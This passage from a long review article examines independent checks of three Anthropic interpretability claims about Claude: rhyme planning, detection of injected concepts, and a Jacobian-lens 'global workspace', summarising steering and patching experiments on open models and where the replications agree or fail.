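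### Jacopin's stress test

Jacopin's paper of September 2026 stays closest to Anthropic's own experiment, with CLT features and the same suppress-and-inject design. He used four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and ran everything on one consumer graphics card. He also separated the original result into three claims that can be true or false independently:

1. Steering changes the rhyme from only one position.
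2. That position is the newline before the line.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone would also fit improvisation, because the one effective position could be the point just before the rhyme.

Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Each prompt was a four-line poem that broke off just before its last word. He steered at every token position with eight strengths and recorded the probability of the injected word. Before steering, that probability was below about one in a million in every case.

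| Model | CLT features | Original rhyme | Best strength | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 25 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 25 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1 | 0.0000045 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 5 | 0.0000018 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 10 | 0.0000015 |
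| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 0.0000008 |

Every combination had a single effective position, so the first claim also held here. In six of the seven, that position was the final token of the prompt, right before the missing word, and in the other it was one token earlier. Only the first two effects were large enough to change what the model would write. Jacopin also reexamined 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature from his earlier work. Of these, 247 had a detectable effect, which always peaked at the final token.

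That count is weak evidence of where a model chooses a rhyme, because a push in almost any direction has the most effect just before the output. In a control with randomly chosen features, 25 of 30 also had their greatest effect on their own preferred word at the final token, though the effects were far smaller.

The newline is the more interesting position, and steering there did nothing to the target word in any of the seven combinations at any strength. Features pointing to rhyme words were also about as common in the middle of a line as at a newline. (Jacopin writes that they were never more common at the newline, but his figures show a slight excess in three of the seven, at most 0.76 per cent of active features against 0.69.)

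A model with only one word left to write has nothing to plan, so Jacopin repeated the experiment with the prompt cut off at the last newline, which left the model to write the whole final line. Steering at the newline strongly affected the line's first word instead of its last. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 samples. The typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out," which still ends in the poem's original rhyme.

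Lines rhyming with "around" increased from 21 to 38 out of 720. Some of them repeated "around" as the last word, and without those the increase was from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance. Stricter recounts that exclude any line containing "around" leave only 17 steered lines, too few to be much help.

Unlike the tests above, Jacopin's last test did not depend on having found the right features. He wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme. He replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire residual stream at the newline, at every layer, with the one from the other poem in the pair. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the test was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4 per cent.

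The activations on the two newlines differed, so the newline contained some information about the preceding word. As in most of Ma and Rui's models, that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme. The test does not show when Gemma 2 2B selects a word, because the last word of the third line stayed in place and the model could attend to it at any time.

### A boundary condition

Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition, meaning that the newline effect Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku does not appear in models this small with transcoders like these. An earlier version, submitted to the BlackboxNLP reproducibility challenge, presented improvisation as a finding. After the reviewers objected, he changed the verdict on the second and third claims to "not recovered".

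He has good reason for caution because his setup differs from the original. He puts his models at a hundredth to a thousandth of Haiku's size, which must be an estimate because Anthropic has not published how large Haiku is. He also describes his transcoders as ten to two thousand times narrower than Anthropic's. The upper figure seems to come from comparing the features in one layer with Anthropic's total, and comparing totals gives a range of about 12 to 70. Even so, a narrower transcoder can easily lack a feature for a particular planned word.

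He also found his features differently, by searching for ones whose output directions point towards rhyming words, whereas Anthropic's team traced theirs back from a finished line. His search favours features that make the model say a word immediately, and it could miss one that represents a word for later use. The features he suppressed were not active at the final token, so he never tested the effect of suppressing an active plan.

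Finally, Anthropic published no steering strengths. The best strength in Jacopin's tests ranged from 1 to 25, and in one case replacing a single injected feature increased the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. An outsider who finds no sign of a plan at the newline therefore cannot easily tell whether the plan is absent or the settings are wrong.

The patching test avoids the problems of width, feature search and strength, but it covers only Gemma 2 2B. The remaining explanation is a difference between models. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B does not use the newline, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B responds to steering there. Jacopin ends by asking for the smallest model in which the full result replicates. Ma and Rui's figures already show that the newline effect in the Gemma 3 family starts somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters, although they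 did not look for features of planned words.

| Check | First public version | Lag | Author shared with the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | August 2025 | 5 months | None | No planning in Gemma 2 2B on one couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | January 2026 | 10 months | McDougall | Newline steering works well in two model types |
| Hanna and Ameisen | April 2026 | 13 months | Ameisen | Rhymes can be steered, but lines do not prepare for them |
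| Ma and Rui | May 2026 | 14 months | None | Newline matters in 1 of 14 models |
| Jacopin | September 2026 | 18 months | None | Newline effect absent in four small models |

(Maar and colleagues had submitted their paper in 2025 to ICLR, a conference that posts submissions online, so counting that version would shorten their lag by a few months.)

All five are transfer tests, so every part of the claim about Haiku itself still rests on Anthropic's own experiments: the "rabbit" and "habit" features on the newline, the finding that steering works only from there, and the 70 per cent success rate. The features are the least supported part, because none of the three independent teams has found features for specific candidate words on the newline of any model. Rerunning the original experiments would require Haiku's activations and the 30-million-feature transcoder, and Anthropic has released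 neither.

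## Detecting injected concepts in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

On 29 October 2025, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced that Claude models can sometimes notice when researchers have added a concept to their activations. This was the company's next prominent claim about closed models after the rhyme-planning claim, and outside checks appeared within weeks rather than five months. The experiment needs only a steering vector and a short prompt, so anyone with an open-weight model could try it. Ten months of such attempts, none of them on Claude, produced successes, failures and several reinterpretations.

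### Injecting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, started with 50 randomly chosen words, such as "bread" and "secrecy". For each word he recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request like "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words. The difference, v, is the concept vector. To inject the concept, he added v to the residual stream h at one layer, multiplied by a strength α:

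h′ = h + αv

The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer. Another Claude model graded the answers, and a trial counted as a success only if the answer met four criteria:

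1. It claims to detect an injected thought.
2. It names the right concept.
3. It reports the detection before mentioning the concept.
4. It is coherent.

The third criterion matters because steering a model towards a concept makes it talk about that concept, so it could infer the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied any injection, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer.

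With the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and the best strength, Opus 4.1 met all four criteria in about 20 per cent of trials. Opus 4 did about as well. None of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. (Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is still far below 20.)

In Lindsey's controls, the same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The model detected random vectors only when they were much larger, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. Lindsey also considered whether the model claims a detection just so that it can talk about the concept. When the prompt let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18 per cent. But detection did depend on telling the model about injections. When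 Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Lindsey described the ability as highly unreliable and left one part of his definition of introspection untested. For a report to count as introspection, the model should first represent internally that it is having a certain thought, instead of simply being pushed towards a word. He had only indirect evidence that the models did this, and much of the later criticism is about this gap.

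### A claim with two birthdays

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* first appeared on Anthropic's website in October 2025, and its preprint is dated 5 January 2026. The lags here are counted from October because the web page was the first public version. If they were counted from January, several of the checks would have negative lags.

By that measure, the first check took less than five weeks. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, credit Neev Parikh with an open-source replication from November 2025 and based their code on it. In December 2025, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* reported the same 20 per cent success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model presumably far smaller than Opus.

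### Detection or confusion?

The first serious objection also came in November. In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet ran a simplified version of the experiment on Mistral 22B and smaller models. Injections made these models answer "yes" when asked whether they detected a thought, but sometimes also when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3.

Godet's explanation starts from the logit difference between "yes" and "no", which is strongly negative when the model would normally answer a question with a firm "no". Almost any large disturbance tends to move this difference closer to zero. This can look like detection even when the control question gives the expected result, as in this example with invented numbers.

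| Question | Difference before injection | Difference after injection | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −6 | +2 | Yes |
| Do you believe that 1 + 1 = 3? | −12 | −4 | No |

The injection moves both questions by 8 but changes only the first answer. Counting answers, as Lindsey did for his control questions, would miss the shift in the second. Godet instead compared the logits and found that they followed the same pattern for both questions when the injection strength and layer varied. The comparison relied mainly on one vector, for text in capitals. A reader later tried word vectors on two Gemma 2 models and found that results for the two questions clearly differed for some concepts but not for others.

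On 21 December, vgel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* reported a more favourable result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The experiment injected the concept only during the first part of the conversation and removed it before asking the question, so the model had to rely on traces left at earlier tokens. Injecting the "cat" vector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15 to 0.52 per cent, a change too small to notice from reading the answers. With a longer prompt that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included Lindsey's abstract, injection raised the probability from 0.76 to 53.1 per cent. With filler text of the same length instead, the probability reached only 4.2 per cent.

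On unrelated questions after the same long prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.001 to 0.005 per cent. When a probability is this small, even a large shift in logits of the kind that worried Godet barely changes it. The fivefold increase is about 1.6 in logits, compared with about 5.0 for the increase from 0.76 to 53.1 per cent on the question about injected thoughts. So the injection pushed answers to unrelated questions towards "yes" roughly a third as much. A uniform push can't explain the whole effect, though it probably explains some of it.

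A week later, Godet published a new test in *Introspection via localization* (2025), asking the model which of several sentences contained the injected thought. A general tendency to say "yes" would not help the model choose the right sentence. Godet now concluded that even models with a few billion parameters have some introspective ability.

### A signal that fades near the output

In February 2026, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues expanded vgel's post into a full study, *Latent Introspection*. They tested nine concepts under 24 prompts. Injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes", averaged over the concepts, from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent without an explanation and from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent with one. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

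They also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. With the explanatory prompt, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Anyone who read only the model's answers would therefore underestimate how much information it had about the injection.

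Other results make it harder to say what the model detects. The most accurate prompt was a vague question about whether a concept seemed salient, preceded by filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that researchers had altered its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. On questions that many people get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections made "yes" up to 25.8 percentage points more likely, and under several prompts the answers to these questions shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. This fits Godet's account, since a disturbance should affect answers most where the model is already unsure.

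The explanation did not help every model either. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The Qwen model could also pick the injected concept from a list of nine when its answer was read from its activations at layer 62. Under the most favourable prompt, its choices contained 1.66 bits of information about the concept, about as much as narrowing nine options to three. It almost always recognised "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues took this as evidence against generic noise.

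### Apples

In their March 2026 study, Lederman and Mahowald ran Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models with 821 concepts, including his original 50. The ranges below run from the worst layer to the best and are based only on coherent answers, including those in which the model denied being able to introspect.

| Model | Claimed a detection | Named the right concept | False positives |
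|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The wrong answers were the most informative. If a model could partly read the content of an injection, one would expect near misses, such as "rock" for "boulders". Instead, about three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. (Lindsey had seen something similar. When an unreleased version of Opus 4 claimed a detection although he had injected nothing, its most common answers were "apple" and "elephant".)

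On this evidence, Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. Correct names would then come from ordinary steering, with the injected vector pushing the model towards "bread" until it outputs the word. They tested this by ending the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. The timing of guesses also supported their explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while right ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

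Their controls also show how much of the raw detection rate can be bias. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald reinterpreted this control after the first version of their paper, and focused their later experiments on layers where the two rates differed. Even at one of these layers, with a strong injection, Qwen reported in 29 per cent of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a thought in itself more often than it made either of these claims.

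### Inside the detector

Also in March, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components behind detection, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. It found "gate features" that promote a default answer of "no", and features earlier in the network that respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from naming.

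Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors point in a "yes" direction. If they did, reversing a vector that triggered detection should push the model towards "no". They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors in one direction and then in the other. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of the pairs. This is good evidence against a single "yes" direction, but not against Godet's kind of confusion, which doesn't depend on direction.

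Detection depended heavily on the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injected concept in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there had been an injection. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released snapshots from each stage, could first distinguish trials with an injection from those without one after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but also led to false positives in 7.3 per cent of trials. A model's low score may therefore partly reflect training that discourages it from claiming to have thoughts.

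This study doesn't count as independent. Macar's co-authors include Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who co-wrote the rhyme-planning paper. Macar says the two advised the project through an Anthropic fellowship programme.

### Nothing in 400 trials

An independent researcher later tried to replicate the result on Llama 3.1 405B. Applying all four of Lindsey's criteria, the researcher found no successes in 400 injection trials and no false positives in 80 controls. The concept did not appear in the text after weak injections, which left it coherent, and appeared only amid nonsense after strong ones. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability to detect injected concepts depends on how Anthropic trains Claude.

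This result is compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's findings on the same model, despite appearing to contradict them. They found the strongest effects at layer 30. At layer 70 the detection rate was only 4.3 per cent, and at layer 80 the model named the right concept 0.7 per cent of the time. The failed attempt tried layers 70, 84, 90 and 100, a reasonable choice because Opus 4.1 had done best at about that relative depth. At a success rate of 0.7 per cent, 400 trials would produce about three successes, and fewer once incoherent answers are excluded. The attempt also covered only two concepts, love and capital letters, and used weights stored at reduced precision to save money. It shows that settings that worked on Claude can fail on another model, but it is weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability.

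### Injections and odd prompts

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) added a control that the earlier studies lacked. In Lindsey's design, every trial is either normal or injected, so a model that succeeds could be detecting that someone altered its activations or only that something is unusual. In the control trials, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. These trials are unusual, but the researchers inject nothing into the activations.

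Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could choose only between an injection and nothing, but they also frequently labelled the odd prompts as injections. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection.

That mistake is understandable, since neither available answer was right for an odd prompt. In a second version, the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result, but it failed this harder test too.

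Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models cannot introspect. They point out that a model could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. Passing their test would not prove introspection either, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large would detect many injections without any self-knowledge.

### Small models and a stricter baseline

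The most recent check is Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, dated 24 August 2026. It covers eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and more than 78,000 measurements. Ferrara altered the residual stream, an attention head or a sparse autoencoder feature while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed.

The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The pooled result was 0.5007. Ferrara also tested how large an undetected effect could be, and found an upper limit of 0.15 percentage points of AUROC.

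Linear probes on the altered activations nevertheless detected the intervention, with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated its strength. A model trained to report such changes scored close to 1. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same answer to the question, but it reported lower confidence in that answer after an intervention, with an AUROC of 0.647. The models' answers otherwise showed no sign of the intervention.

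This result is hard to reconcile with the 20 per cent reported for Llama 3.1 8B or with Godet's test using sentences. Model size cannot explain the difference, because those models were small too. But the tasks differ in several ways. Lindsey describes injected thoughts in his prompt and asks the model to report them, and his vectors represent words the model can say. Many of Ferrara's interventions did not represent such words. A model that mostly detected being pushed towards a word might pass Lindsey's test and fail Ferrara's.

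| Check | First public version | Lag from October 2025 | Lag from January 2026 | Author shared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godet's first post | November 2025 | Under 5 weeks | Negative | None |
| vgel | December 2025 | 8 weeks | Negative | None |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | February 2026 | 4 months | 1 month | None |
| Lederman and Mahowald | March 2026 | 5 months | 2 months | None |
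| Macar and colleagues | March 2026 | 5 months | 2 months | Lindsey |
| Singh and colleagues | May 2026 | 7 months | 4 months | None |
| Ferrara | August 2026 | 10 months | 7 months | None |

### Three claims in one score

Lindsey's 20 per cent counts the trials in which the model both noticed an injected concept and named it. Readers easily take this success as evidence that the model can observe its own workings. Noticing, naming and self-observation are separate abilities, and much of the apparent disagreement between the checks comes from treating them as one.

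The claim that some models can detect a disturbance has the best support. Independent teams found this ability in several open models of 32 billion parameters or more, with few or no false positives, though a bias towards "yes" inflates some of the rates. Results depend heavily on the prompt, the layer and the measure. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' tests, yet Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 88.6 per cent accuracy from the same model by reading its probabilities after an explanatory prompt.

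Evidence that models can identify the injected concept is much weaker. They name the right concept more often than chance, but steering alone could produce this, and how often they answer "apple" suggests that they are often guessing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' list of nine concepts is the best evidence that models can identify what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection may make a model more likely to name a concept without the model recognising that the concept was injected.

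The third claim is that models have privileged access, meaning that their reports depend on internal states that an observer could not infer from the text. Singh and colleagues grant that injection experiments meet this condition by design, because nothing in the prompt reveals whether a concept was injected. The stronger claim that the model represents its own activations as altered and reports on that remains unsupported. General sensitivity to anything unusual would explain the open-model results equally well.

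Lindsey did not make the stronger claim. He defined introspective awareness functionally, warned that the mechanism might be shallow, and said that the models could have invented many details in their descriptions. The checks cast more doubt on what readers might take "introspection" to mean than on his measurements.

### Untested on Claude

Singh and colleagues note that they could not replicate the original experiment directly, because nobody outside Anthropic can access the internals of the Claude model that Lindsey tested. The 20 per cent success rate, the absence of false positives and the peak two thirds of the way through the network therefore come only from Lindsey's own runs. The same is true of his comparisons with unreleased versions of Claude, including models without the later stages of training and models trained to avoid refusals. Those comparisons are his main evidence that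 training affects the ability in Claude, although the Gemma and OLMo results make that effect more plausible.

The newer controls might give different results on Opus. It may be better than Qwen at telling an injection from an odd prompt, or its wrong guesses may be closer to the injected concept. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 could copy a sentence correctly while reporting a concept injected over the same words, so it does not simply mistake injections for text. But he did not ask it to choose between an injection and a manipulated prompt. Outsiders could run the odd prompts on any publicly available Claude model, but not the injected trials needed for comparison.

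## The J-space result, checked before publication

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic announced another finding about Claude's internals, and this time an outside check came out the same day. Anthropic had sent an advance draft to Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two researchers he was supervising had already tried the method on an open-weight model. The lag is therefore zero, although Nanda does not say how long the work took.

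### A shared working memory

A model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has to identify the animal as a spider, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a direction for "spider" in Claude's middle layers. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. They argue that Claude uses a small set of such directions as a working memory that many parts of the network write to and read from. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious thought, but take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

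They found these directions with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. It lists how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. Here the vector that changes first is the residual stream at layer L and token position t, and the one that responds is the final-layer residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and 1,000 prompts:

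J_L = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_L(t) over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h_L, they compute

readout = softmax(W norm(J_L h_L))

where norm rescales the vector, W converts it into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In words, the lens estimates which tokens a small change in the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context. If J_L left every vector unchanged, the formula would give the logit lens.

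The averaging determines what the lens can find. Suppose that a nudge in direction A raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 in each of two contexts, while a nudge in direction B raises it by 5 in one and lowers it by 5 in the other. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens finds A and misses B. In October 2026, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, put this in a general form. For any direction v of length 1,

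size of J_L v = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

where a is the average size of the effect, ρ_τ measures how steady it is across later tokens, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. The last two lie between 0 and 1. For direction B, ρ_c is 0, however large a may be. So the lens favours directions with strong, steady and consistent effects, which is roughly what a shared memory would need. Ostrow and colleagues leave open whether such directions amount to a global workspace.

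### The evidence from Claude

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations, but it seems to matter far out of proportion to that share.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

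On 50 two-step questions like the one about spiders, replacing the unspoken step with a different one changed the model's top answer to the correct answer for the new step in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Two further findings best distinguish a workspace from a collection of good steering vectors. The first is selectivity. After Claude had read a Spanish passage and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French", it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The second is that Sonnet 4.5's layers divide into three blocks: an early block where the lens output is mostly noise, a long middle block that Gurnee and colleagues identify as the workspace, and a short final block devoted to the next token.

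### What replicated on Qwen

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda, Blank and Bhatia (2026) ran a transfer test on Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each and wrote new test questions to suit the model's abilities.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual: an English concept behind an answer in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping | |
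| Typo | Replicated | |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success | |
| Association: a concept that the text suggests | Poor scores, counted as a success | The test accepted only one answer |
| Verbal report: swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak positive effect | |
| Multihop recall: swapping the unspoken step | Weak, and swapping the answer worked better | The questions were too easy |
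| Poetry: swapping the planned rhyme | Failed | Experimenter error or a weaker model |
| Arithmetic: reading and swapping intermediate results | Failed | Experimenter error or a weaker model |

The association result depends on judgement. For the reading tests, the three researchers used the harmonic mean of the right word's rank in the lens, a lenient measure. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 have an ordinary mean of 34 but a harmonic mean of about 2, so a few good readings can outweigh a complete miss. Even by this measure, they describe the association scores as poor. They count the test as a success because, when they looked through examples, relevant words ranked much higher than others. They may well be right, since a sentence about a funeral could suggest "grief", "loss" or "death", and only one of these would have counted as correct. But they made this judgement after seeing the scores, so the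 result is weaker evidence than the multilingual one.

The multihop result is the most informative, because it revives an explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude. Nanda's example is a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might never take the step "France" at all. It might combine a general sense of Frenchness, f, with a direction for capitals, c, and get Paris. If k stands for "is a country" and g for the Chinese counterpart of f, then

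France = f + k and Paris = f + c

China = g + k and Beijing = g + c

China − France = g − f = Beijing − Paris

Swapping the country would then change the activations exactly as swapping the capital does, so a successful swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. On Claude, the country swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which this explanation does not predict. On Qwen, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the country. Nanda and his co-authors suspect that their questions contained too many pairs like France and Paris. Harder questions could settle this, but so far the experiment doesn't show that Qwen reasons through a separate step.

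They offer two explanations for the poetry failure. Earlier checks of rhyme planning make the second, that Qwen 3.6 may not plan rhymes at the start of a line, more plausible. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped a planned "fight" for "light" at that position in Claude, the line's ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". But Ma and Rui had found a usable rhyme there in only one of 14 open models, and it was not a Qwen model.

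Nanda says he has replicated the paper's core claims, by which he mainly means that models store intermediate results in a common space and that the lens gives some access to it. The multilingual swaps support this. But the Claude experiments he found most convincing tested multi-step reasoning, including poetry and arithmetic, and these gave weak results or failed on Qwen, so his confidence rests largely on Anthropic's own data. He also writes that he already suspected such a space existed and so needed little persuading.

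In a result that Anthropic had not reported, the team also found that the lens often showed Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences, including puns and the first lines of poems. These phrases are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to identify "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a joke, but removing them had little effect. Nanda and his co-authors call the finding preliminary.

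### An hour on eight chips

Computing the lens requires one backward pass per prompt for each dimension of the residual stream. A backward pass is the calculation that traces an output back to earlier activations. For a hypothetical model with 5,000 dimensions, 1,000 prompts would require 5 million passes, and 10 prompts would require 50,000. Gurnee and colleagues tested smaller samples on Sonnet 4.5 and found that 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000. Even with 10 prompts, the lens was better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts.

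This makes the method practical for very large models. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia also used 4 prompts to compute a lens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters. This took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they say they did not check it very hard.

They found that a coding agent with access to the paper could build the lens fairly well. It was harder to make sure that the agent had also implemented the tests correctly, so they recommend reading some of the results by hand. A test that is too hard for the model can make a working lens look broken.

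### Public lenses and a laptop

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, links to open code for the method and an interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models, so outsiders could start with a finished lens. One reader of Nanda's review reported using a public lens for Qwen2.5 7B to detect when the model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the reader had set as the threshold in advance. This result is consistent with Nanda's prediction that the lens would be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

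*JLence*, an undated project, rebuilds the method from someone else's description of it, without using Anthropic's code, and runs it on an Apple laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Computing a full lens took about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20 minutes for Gemma 2 9B. The developer reports that five of six headline findings reproduced on models of this size. One of them is that swapping "France" for "China" changes a model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. Many of the figures the project matches come from the second-hand description, so it partly tests that description rather than Anthropic's paper.

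The sixth finding, selectivity, did not reproduce. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about the language, but also made it continue the passage in French. On Gemma 2 9B, the France–China swap even made the model give Beijing as Germany's capital. These look like the effects of ordinary steering vectors.

A second test of selectivity, also on Gemma 2 9B, is harder to interpret. It compared the performance loss after removing J-space directions with the loss after removing random ones.

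| Directions removed | Loss in multi-step reasoning | Loss in automatic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The developer counts this as a failure because removing random directions damaged reasoning almost as much. However, the result is weak evidence for selectivity, because removing the J-space hurt reasoning about twice as much as it hurt automatic tasks, while removing random directions did not.

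Gurnee and colleagues had said they did not know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, so a failure at 9 billion parameters does not contradict their results on Claude. But the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B did not cover selectivity, so one of the most distinctive parts of the claim has no independent support.

### Hoel and the missing blocks

Soon after the release, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that the theory behind the paper is close to unfalsifiable. The lens is built to find whatever the model is disposed to say, and the paper then treats the model's reports as evidence that the lens has found a workspace. If the lens results and the reports both come from the same disposition, they are unlikely to conflict.

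This applies best to the experiments on verbal report, where Gurnee and colleagues expected some relationship by construction, and less well to the spider experiment. A direction that makes Claude more likely to say "ant" could easily have made it answer "ant", and the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that it would answer 6 instead.

Hoel accepts that the three blocks of layers are a real prediction. The researchers compute a separate Jacobian for each layer, so the method does not force neighbouring layers to resemble each other. They found the blocks by measuring how similar the directions for different tokens are within each layer, then comparing these patterns between layers. Someone at the AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar analysis on a range of open models, apparently with Anthropic's code. Hoel sees no sharp three-part structure in the results, although many of these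 models can also reason in several steps. He stresses that the results are early and that the analysis is neither his own nor an exact replication.

The finding on Qwen 3.6 27B supports the same conclusion. Nanda and his co-authors saw somewhat similar but less clean blocks, with two or three overlapping bands where Anthropic's figure has a single workspace, for a total of four or five bands. Gurnee and colleagues had also warned that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that showing only 25 layers exaggerates their sharpness.

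So there is little disagreement about what open models look like. Hoel thinks the missing blocks undermine one of the few testable parts of the workspace theory. They matter less to Nanda, because a model could keep intermediate results in a common format without its layers dividing neatly into three. He takes no strong view on whether the J-space resembles a global workspace. The claim that models reuse directions for intermediate concepts doesn't depend on the three-part structure, which should count as a finding about Sonnet 4.5.

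(*JLence* also reports three zones, but it measures how often the lens's top token matches the model's own prediction. That match is bound to become perfect at the last layer, so it is a much easier test than the one Hoel has in mind.)

### How independent is an invited review?

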